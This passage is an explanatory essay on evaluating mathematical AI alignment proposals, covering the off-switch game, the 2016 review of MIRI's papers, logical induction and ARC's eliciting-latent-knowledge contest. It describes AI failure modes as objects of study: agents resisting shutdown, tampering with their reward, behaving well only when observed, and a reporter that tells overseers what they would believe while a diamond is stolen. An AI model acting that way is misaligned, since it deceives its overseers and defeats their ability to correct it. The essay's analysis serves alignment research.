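# How to judge a mathematical AI alignment proposal that has no institution behind it

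## What is being judged, and six questions to ask of it

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines its central problem as the gap between the true objective (what people want from a system) and the proxy (what the training process rewards). An alignment proposal describes a way to close that gap, or to keep a system safe where the gap remains. Many proposals are engineering, such as a new training method tested on existing models. Others are mathematical. They describe an idealised AI system in symbols, state a property it ought to have, and prove that the system has it.

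Some mathematical alignment proposals come from people with no university, large laboratory or peer-reviewed journal behind them. "Without institutional backing" is a loose label that covers engineers and philosophers who publish alone, contributors to online forums, and small nonprofits that employ several mathematicians but stand outside academia. Such authors may be well trained and even well funded, but their readers lack the usual signals of quality, such as an employer who vetted the author or referees who read the proofs. Those signals, including peer review, are fallible, but a reader with little mathematics often has nothing else to go on, so when they are missing, somebody has to judge the work itself.

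### Putting a proposal into symbols

Formalising a proposal means restating it in definitions, symbols and rules that fix what each claim means. Take corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a standard model of an agent that acts step by step, sees only part of its surroundings, and collects a numerical reward at each step. It represents shutdown as an action called OFF, which always moves the world into a null state where the reward is zero forever. It represents tampering as an action called REWIRE, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. Definitions this exact make it possible to prove theorems. One of the paper's theorems is that no single reward function, for an agent that maximises the discounted sum of its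 rewards, can meet all five of an earlier paper's criteria for corrigibility in every model of this kind.

The exactness makes OFF less realistic. OFF works every time and from every state, whereas a real off switch might do little to a system that had copied itself to other machines. Whether that matters depends on what the author goes on to claim.

### Three claims in one

A formal alignment proposal usually makes three claims: the theorem follows from its assumptions (validity), the assumptions hold for real AI systems (fit), and the result would reduce danger (benefit). A proof can establish validity, but not fit or benefit.

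A small model from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) makes the separation visible. A robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, in which case a human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot wants what the human wants but is unsure how good the action is. Let $U$ be the action's value to the human, with being switched off worth 0. A rational human who knows $U$ allows the action when $U$ is positive and blocks it when $U$ is negative. The robot's incentive to wait is then

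$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average under the robot's own beliefs. $\Delta$ is never negative, because a human who knows $U$ does at least as well as a robot that has to guess it.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to the action being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, since the human blocks the action if it is bad. So $\Delta$ is 4, and the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Anyone can check this by hand without observing a robot.

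If the human chooses wrongly with probability $p$, waiting is worth $6 - 10p$, so the robot does better by acting without permission once $p$ passes 0.4. For a robot that is 95 per cent sure of the +10, that threshold falls to 0.05. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same pattern for a robot with normally distributed beliefs, whose incentive to defer weakens if it is too certain and knows the human to be irrational. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed scenarios in which programmers' mistakes in the robot's reward function remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. In a crude version using the toy numbers, a robot that wrongly gives the harmful case no weight expects 10 whether it acts or waits, so it gains nothing by asking.

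The theorem survives all of this untouched. What fails is fit.

Benefit can fail separately. According to the 2017 analysis, a robot that is very unsure of itself defers so often that it is too inefficient to be useful. Its developer then has a motive to build some other kind. $\Delta$ is also only an expected value, so it puts no limit on how bad a rare bad case might be. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats concern with worst cases as a basic difference between alignment and mainstream AI research, which optimises average performance. Alignment work has to bound the worst outcomes and give evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent even when adversarial users try to provoke it.

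### The model-to-world gap

The idealised object in a theorem differs from the AI system that somebody would build, and how well the theorem fits that system depends on this model-to-world gap. Einstein (1921) described the same problem for geometry in *Geometry and Experience*, where he wrote of mathematical propositions that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality." Euclid's axioms concern points and lines that the axioms themselves define. We can learn about measuring rods from them only by adding the proposition that solid bodies arrange themselves in space as Euclid's bodies do, which is a claim about physics that experience can overturn. Applying an alignment theorem to a real system requires a similar claim, such as "this trained network behaves like the agent in Definition 1", and the theorem's proof does nothing to establish it.

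*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) lists four conditions that any proof of a deployed system's safety depends on but does not establish. The verifier that checked the proof must accept only real proofs, the underlying mathematical theory must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system. Pure mathematics also needs the first three, which mathematicians take as shared background. The fourth has no counterpart in pure mathematics, and an adversary can probe the match between model and system. Even for a machine-checked proof, in which a program such as Lean has verified every step, a person must still confirm that the formal statement means what the field means, as *AutoAssumption* (2026) notes.

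Conventional software gives some idea of how much the gap matters in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that keep data consistent across several servers, each with machine-checked proofs. The team found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered, despite more than eight months of looking there. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and a thin layer of unverified code that handled networks and disks. One server was written on the assumption that a single system call would deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when the network delivered only part of it. Another was written for a network that never duplicates packets, so a stale update could overwrite a newer one. The sample is small and the programs were research prototypes.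 Still, the proofs were effective against protocol bugs, which are common in mature unverified systems, and the failures came from the assumptions behind the proofs. A server's surroundings are also far easier to describe than those of an AI system that deals with people.

Researchers disagree about how far the gap can be narrowed for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) aims for a proof that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Failing that, it aims for a proof that bounds the probability of a violation. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replies that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets, and that even with such rules, accurate data on initial conditions would be very hard to get. The main question is whether a world model can be useful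 when it is much less than complete.

Koen Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, grants that "any mathematical proof is a proof inside a model only" and describes two ways to narrow the gap between model and reality. An author can make the model more realistic, for instance by assuming an agent that learns and plans in finite time instead of one with unlimited computing power. Engineers can also make the real system fit the model more closely, as bridge designers do when they divide the strength of their steel by a safety factor of, say, three. The gap is therefore a matter of degree, and an author deserves credit for narrowing it.

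### What an experiment can refute

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation or counterexample would show it to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, traced his interest in the idea to 1919, when he compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend. Astronomers tested this by photographing an eclipse that year, and the theory would have been refuted if they had seen no shift. No comparable observation could have refuted Adler's theory. Popper once told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit it, and Adler easily explained the case, though he had never seen the child. If a theory can explain any behaviour, then behaviour that fits it is only weak evidence that the theory is true.

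Popper concluded from this that people who hold a theory must agree beforehand which observations would refute it. He did not think untestable ideas were worthless, because he thought many scientific theories began as something like myth and became testable later. The same may be true of some ideas in alignment, which is a young field.

His criterion was meant for empirical theories, so applying it to mathematics takes some care. No experiment can refute a theorem. If engineers built a robot on the lines of the off-switch game and it disabled its switch, the inequality $\Delta \geq 0$ would still hold in the model. The engineers would have learned that their robot, or the human supervising it, did not match the model. A mathematical claim is refuted by a counterexample, a specific case that meets the claim's conditions and breaks its conclusion. Euler conjectured that in any polyhedron the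 number of corners, minus edges, plus faces, equals 2. An ordinary cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle is a counterexample, because it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

An experiment can test whether a theorem describes a given system, but it can't test the theorem itself. Calling a theorem "unfalsifiable" is therefore not a criticism of it. But if someone asks what would count against a proposal, saying that its theorem has been proved doesn't answer the question. An author who never names a system has not yet made a claim that an experiment could test.

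Even then, a failed test seldom settles whether to reject a theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that scientists always test a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, so when a prediction fails, logic alone does not determine which part to give up. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws seemed to require. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated its position, and found Neptune in 1846, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, but there was no hidden planet. Newton's theory was wrong, yet astronomers kept it for decades until Einstein's replaced it. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, therefore distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. He argued that an experiment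 can show only that the theories involved in it are inconsistent, and that someone must decide which one to replace.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting result never suffices to refute a theory. He required any rescue of the theory to lead to new predictions that could also fail. Lakatos set a similar standard but applied it to a whole series of theories with a shared core. The same encyclopedia's *Imre Lakatos* describes such a series as progressive if each new version predicts facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions turn out true, and as degenerating otherwise.

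When a test goes against an alignment proposal, its defenders can blame one of many auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a test robot resists shutdown, and the theorem's author replies that its supervisors made too many mistakes. This reply is respectable because it can be tested: with better supervisors, the resistance should stop. If the author replies only that the robot was "not a true instance" of the agent in the theorem, and doesn't explain which robots would be, the theorem is protected from refutation but no longer applies to any identifiable machine. Someone deciding whether to switch on a powerful AI system also can't wait as long for evidence as astronomers did after Copernicus. They first detected the slight annual shift in the stars that his system implied in 1838, nearly three centuries later.

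### The six questions

1. Is the formalism specified? A formalism is specified if a stranger can take its definitions and work out an example, as with the 60–40 robot above. If careful readers get different answers, or cannot get one at all, there is nothing yet to prove or refute.

2. Do the conclusions follow? This is the test of validity. The reader looks for a missing step, an assumption that the author uses without stating, or a counterexample.

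3. Do the assumptions hold of systems that could be built, or do they assume the hard part? Unlimited computing time is an idealisation that later work may remove, whereas "suppose the AI knows what humans value" may be the original problem over again. It also matters how much has to go right: Carey argues for studying guarantees that need only one small verified module to be correct, in place of an entire reward function or set of prior beliefs.

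4. Does the proposal survive known failure cases? Alignment researchers have a stock of ways in which plausible schemes go wrong, among them agents that resist shutdown, agents that tamper with their own reward, and agents that behave well only under observation. An author should be able to put each one into the formalism and show what happens.

5. What observation would count against it, and can anyone make it now? The author should name the system and the result in advance. If only a superhuman AI could supply the test, the author may be right to say so, but fit then rests on argument alone.

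6. Which competent people have tried to break it, and how did the author respond? A proof that nobody has read has no known errors either, so an absence of objections means little until someone qualified has looked for them. Where critics did find a fault, a reply that narrows the claim or yields a new prediction counts in the author's favour, and one that merely redefines a term to escape the objection counts against.

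## The 2016 expert review of MIRI's mathematical papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder whose causes include reducing risks from advanced AI, went to unusual lengths to find competent people who would criticise the mathematics of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Most of that research was in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what reasoning and goal-directed action are. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked with MIRI for years and still found the work hard to assess. The funder explained that few people clearly had the background to judge it, because MIRI stood outside mainstream academia and its work often fit no established subfield.

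### How the review worked

MIRI put forward five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement whose truth already follows from known facts but would take too long to work out. Someone who wonders whether a very distant digit of π is a 7 is uncertain in this way. The remaining paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, dealt with how a program can reason reliably about programs much like itself. (HOL is a formal logic in which software can check proofs.)

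Open Philanthropy asked two groups different questions, according to an email that Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, later published in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). It asked eight external reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) about the papers' arguments, novelty and difficulty, and whether the papers improved understanding of reasoning under limited computing power. It asked four technical advisers, the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, whether more results like these would reduce the risks from AI. Two advisers read each of the four written papers.

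The fifth result, logical induction, had no external reviewer because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

The sample of papers was a little odd. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to see what another hire might add, and wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have collaborated on. Soares considered two of the papers halves of a single result. He thought a different paper, on a problem in game theory, was most likely to impress outsiders, but the reviewers never assessed it.

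### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would get much more done in that time.

The HOL paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the exception. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent logical system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is a problem for a program that has to approve its own replacement. Fallenstein and Kumar built software for a tower of assumptions, in which a system that can survive n rounds of self-replacement checks a successor that can survive n − 1. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer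 estimated that about 20 people had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

Reviewers of the same paper could disagree widely about how difficult its results were. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* concerns a forecaster who learns the outcomes of its predictions only after delays that can grow without limit. One external reviewer thought that any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought that a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor with the right background would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct argument. Both doubted the paper's rigour, but only the second listed faulty steps in the main proof. If Open Philanthropy had hired only the first reviewer, it would have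 received a harsher assessment without that list.

The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. The leading AI systems of 2026 use deep learning, so that condition is closer to being met than it was in 2016.

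The two judgements could differ. One adviser thought the HOL paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because future AI systems would probably reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. In the terms of the previous section, the adviser accepted the paper's validity but doubted its fit and benefit.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000 instead. It conceded that one could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. Much of its reasoning had little to do with the papers. For example, MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values long before most people took an interest, and its staff had spent a great deal of time on the review. Open Philanthropy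 also distrusted its own verdict because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

### Objections and replies

Soares answered the published reviews point by point, and the exchange is a good test of how an author responds to criticism.

The most serious technical objection concerned the main proof in *Asymptotic Convergence*. Among other gaps, the reviewer found that the proof took a bound on probability that holds for a number fixed in advance and applied it to a number that depended on chance. With a die, for example, the chance of rolling at least 6 is one in six, but the chance of rolling at least whatever number comes up is 1. The reviewer suspected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort, and suggested a remedy for this step. In his reply, Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit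 lax" but did not mention the gap involving the random number. His colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications that dealt with two other gaps.

The same reviewer asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which averages several forecasters' predictions, giving more weight to those with better records. Soares replied that this method fails on an example in the paper. In that example, outcomes come in longer and longer runs, one coin toss decides every outcome in a run, and the forecaster learns the results only after the run ends. After a long run of heads, the standard method puts nearly all its weight on the forecaster who always predicts heads, although the next run depends on a new toss. This reply is strong because a sceptic can check it with pencil and paper.

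Other objections were about computing time. *Inductive Coherence* presents a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, with an algorithm whose running time is doubly exponential. If such an algorithm takes $2^{2^n}$ steps, it needs about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and about 18 quintillion for n = 6. Soares answered that MIRI was looking for an ideal standard of reasoning, not a practical algorithm. No program can carry out the existing ideal methods, so he saw a doubly exponential algorithm as progress, mainly because it was computable. That is a fair defence of an early step, but the papers were meant to explain how to reason when computing power is scarce, and a reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found it almost "self-defeating" to approach such a question with unlimited computing power.

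An adviser raised a problem more closely related to safety. Inductive coherence is a guarantee about what a reasoner will believe eventually. A system can satisfy it while being certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing, but a real system has to act before then. Soares replied that he saw the research as filling "the most basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning". This is a more modest claim, but it does not answer the adviser's example. The adviser had also considered whether the paper might be valuable as groundwork, and was not optimistic.

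Soares accepted much of the criticism. A second reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm did better than older ones, and Soares agreed that their absence was a weakness. When a reviewer wrote that *Asymptotic Convergence* added "very little to what is already known", he called the review quite good and agreed with nearly all of it. He thought neither paper was compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, such as two claims that cannot both be true, while *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a way to learn how often statements of a certain kind turn out true. MIRI was surprised that the simplest methods for these two tasks did not fit together, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction.

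Soares traced the remaining dispute to two questions that a referee could not settle by reading a proof. He thought that aligning smarter-than-human AI would be very hard without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. He believed the advisers were less worried about the difficulty of alignment and less hopeful that basic research could have this effect.

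### MIRI's advance predictions

Before the reviews began, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his estimates of the chance that an external reviewer would rate each paper "bad", "meh" or "good".

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What reviewers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive work that few could do |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
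| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Apparently sound, of limited interest |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Simple, with gaps in the main proof |

He was right about the general tone but not about the HOL paper. He also wrote that serious technical flaws would surprise him, but one reviewer then reported "important problems" in a proof.

MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If so, a lukewarm review is weak evidence. Suppose that a paper containing real progress has a 20 per cent chance of a good review, which is Soares's figure for *Inductive Coherence*, and that a paper containing none has a 2 per cent chance. A reader who starts at even odds and then sees one lukewarm review should put the chance of real progress at

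$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 0.45.$$

A good review would raise it to about 0.91. The 2 per cent is invented, but a good review would move it much more than a bad one whatever the exact number. Anyone who accepts MIRI's account of how reviewers behave should give little weight to most bad reviews and much more to a rare good one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, wrote before the reviews that techniques fit for a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He may have been right, but reviewers also react that way to ideas that really are trivial. If both praise and indifference are compatible with success, the reviews can't count against the work. Popper made a similar complaint about psychological theories that could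 explain any behavior. Soares's percentage predictions were better because they could turn out wrong, and one of them did.

### How logical induction works

MIRI released the fifth result in September 2016 as a paper of more than 100 pages. The problem it addresses starts with a defect in ordinary probability theory. Let φ be the claim that a particular distant digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not computed the digit needs a probability between 0 and 1, and the theory does not supply one.

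*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as market prices. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. A slow deductive process, like a community of mathematicians, publishes more theorems each day. Traders are programs that read the price history and place orders.

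The next step is to define what it means to beat the market. On any given day the published theorems rule out some ways of assigning true and false to all sentences and leave others open. A trader's cash and shares have a value under each assignment W that remains open. If $T_i$ is what the trader buys and sells on day i, that value on day n is

$$W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big).$$

A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all open assignments, are bounded below but not above, so that the trader risks a limited amount and can gain an unlimited amount. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

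Suppose that a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and that a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader ever risks losing is the $4.50 it has spent by day 9, when the shares might still be worthless. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead, and by day 1,000 it is $500 ahead. Its profit has no limit, so this market fails the criterion.

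Suppose a market trades a long series of claims, each stating that a certain very distant digit of π is a 7. Assume that a tenth of the claims are true, and that no efficient program can compute the digits in time or pick out a group in which 7s are more common. If the market keeps charging 30 cents, a trader can sell one share of each claim. A thousand sales bring in $300, and when mathematicians eventually settle the claims, the trader pays $1 for each true one, or about $100 in total. To limit its risk, the trader waits for old bets to settle before making many new ones. If the market charges 4 cents, the trader buys instead, and a thousand shares cost $40 and pay about $100. To keep both strategies from profiting indefinitely, the market's price for new claims has to approach 10 cents. Once deduction reaches a particular digit, the price of that claim goes to $0 or $1.

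The same argument works for patterns in general. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues informally that a logical inductor must learn any efficiently recognisable pattern, because a clever trader could exploit one that the prices ignored. Prices settle down for the same reason. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could make 20 cents a share on every swing by buying low and selling high.

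The paper's main theorem is that a computer program can calculate prices for a market that withstands all efficient traders at once. It isn't obvious that such a market could exist. Each day the program takes a longer list of traders, caps the losses of each, and merges them into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which the merged trader can make almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

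The difficulty is that trades and prices depend on each other. For example, the sentence "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents" is true when its price is below 50 cents, so everybody should buy it. At any higher price it is false, so everybody should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring that a trader's orders change smoothly as prices change. A trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between, and the program can set the price there.

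The definitions are exact enough for a stranger to work out examples, and anyone can check the proofs. How well the result fits its purpose is a separate question. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a date after which its price will stay above 99 cents, or any other chosen level short of $1. A program that could do this could also decide which sentences are provable, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that. A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had suspected a similar problem in that paper, that nobody could tell how close a probability was to its final value. Logical induction is a much better result than its predecessor, but anyone who had to rely on one of its probabilities today would still face that problem.

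### One reviewer and $3.75 million

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, not far short of the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* adds that the annual amount was half of what MIRI conservatively expected it could usefully spend each year, and that MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere.

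Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for increasing its support so soon. The first was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The second reason was that it had since made several more grants in the area, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

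Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make such a grant to any laboratory because of one review, and that, given its advisers' opinions, it was on balance still sceptical of the research. But it had become more confident that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can act on that chance even if it thinks the work will probably come to nothing, provided the possible benefit is large and few others will pay for it.

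In 2017, Dewey thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they had little other alignment research to draw on. Once he allowed for alternatives, such as training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, he put the chance at about 10 per cent. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design or repair a working AI system. He also noted that the work had few strong advocates among AI researchers, though some had taken up other problems that MIRI posed, such as corrigibility. Still, he wanted MIRI to continue at roughly its existing size, because other funders were likely to neglect the research and because MIRI's staff, whose judgement he respected, were far more hopeful than he was.

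It is hard to say how much of the new grant was due to one reviewer. The new reviewer read a finished paper that was stronger than most of what the 2016 panel had read, so either better work or a friendlier reviewer could explain the change of tone. Open Philanthropy did not report asking the new reviewer about the old papers, or asking the old external reviewers about the new one. Experiments on conference reviewing have found that referees often disagree about a single paper, and the two estimates of "a day or two" and a couple of weeks are a mild example of such disagreement.

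The 2017 review is also harder to learn from than those of 2016. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, and its announcement gives the verdict without the reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the praise was for the theorem, its relevance to safety, or both. They can rely only on the reviewer's reputation, which is the sort of signal that MIRI's papers had lacked. By contrast, a reader of the 2016 exchange can follow the argument about coin tosses and decide who was right.

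### MIRI and logical induction since then

MIRI has since given up the programme the reviewers examined. According to Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI's top priority became public communication and policy because it had grown more pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024), a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month.

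MIRI attributed the closure to a shortage of time, so the closure does not refute the mathematics. It also does not support the claim that the work would make AI safer. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. This is an insider's opinion, and it concerns the team's influence on other researchers more than the safety of any system.

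Researchers still refer to logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, presents it as one answer to the question of how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. The question comes up in a discussion of AI agents that can read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove certain things about each other with a fixed amount of computation. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites the logical induction paper along with several others by MIRI researchers. Neither work applies logical induction to a deployed AI system. Still, ten years after the review, it is part of the theoretical literature, which is more than the 2016 reviewers expected of the papers that led to it.

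## The 2022 contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers in 2016, later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for progress on a problem it had not solved. ARC had published a list of the ways in which earlier proposals failed, so contestants knew the test in advance, whereas the reviewers of MIRI's papers had to decide for themselves what made a paper good.

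### The guarded diamond

The problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge is information that an AI model uses in its internal calculations but does not show in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a plan and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system searches through many plans and executes one whose predicted video looks good to people.

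Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One plan might keep the diamond on its pedestal, while another lets a thief take it and leaves a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. The videos look the same, so people rate them equally. But the predictor must have represented the screen, or it could not have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft. ARC wanted a way to get that information from the predictor by asking it whether the diamond is still there.

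Engineers would give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training.

The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the vault and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator uses only the video and the plan, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

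| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain cases like the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answers. People cannot supply reliable answers for cases like the third row, because they would be fooled too. If they mislabel a few training cases, training even favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

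### Builder and breaker

ARC tests a training strategy with a game in which a "builder" proposes the strategy and a "breaker" looks for a way it could fail. Christiano and his co-authors play the first round with the strategy just described.

1. The builder proposes a strategy: train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail. Here the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of events linked by probabilities, but their two networks contain different concepts.
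3. The builder says which reporter ought to result in that world, namely the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead, namely the human simulator.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that the training would produce the good reporter after all. If the argument works, the breaker has to find another counterexample. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

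The breaker's world only has to be possible, not likely, but the failure in it must be clear-cut. The model must understand the question, have the information to answer it correctly, and still give a plainly wrong answer.

In the next round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets training questions wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a human who checks all 100. This reporter answers the training questions correctly but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

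The builder then gives people AI assistants that can do science and explain the physics to them. The breaker replies that training a network to predict may be a much more efficient way to acquire such knowledge than any process people can follow, so assistants good enough to explain everything might need far more computation than the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues count this as a failure because they want a solution that takes only slightly more resources than building the system without it. Otherwise developers would have a reason to skip it.

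By the time of the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had collected nine features of worlds in which the known strategies failed. One was that direct translation is arbitrarily complex and slow while simulating a human is easy. Another was that nothing anyone does after tampering can reveal it. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required an entry to work in a world with all nine features, or to show that some of them were impossible or could not occur together.

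### A winning proposal and how it fails

Sam Marks won $20,000, the most ARC paid for any entry, for the idea that small changes in the world should change an honest reporter's answers only a little.

In an imagined series of robberies, the thief raises the screen in 1 second, then ½ second, then ¼ second, and so on. On the tenth attempt this takes about 1/500 of a second, which for the first time is quick enough to fall between two frames of the camera. In reality the ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical, and the diamond is gone after both. The direct translator says the diamond is gone every time. The human simulator says it is gone after the first nine attempts, when a person could see the screen go up, but safe after the tenth.

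So the training could penalise sudden jumps. Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, written as a list of numbers, and let $r(z)$ be the probability that the reporter gives to the diamond being on its pedestal. For two nearby states $z$ and $z'$, a simple version of the penalty is

$$\frac{|r(z)-r(z')|}{\lVert z-z'\rVert}.$$

Suppose the states for the ninth and tenth attempts are 0.1 apart. The translator's answer is 0.01 both times, so its penalty is zero. The simulator's answer rises from 0.01 to 0.99, which gives a penalty of 9.8, so training favours the translator.

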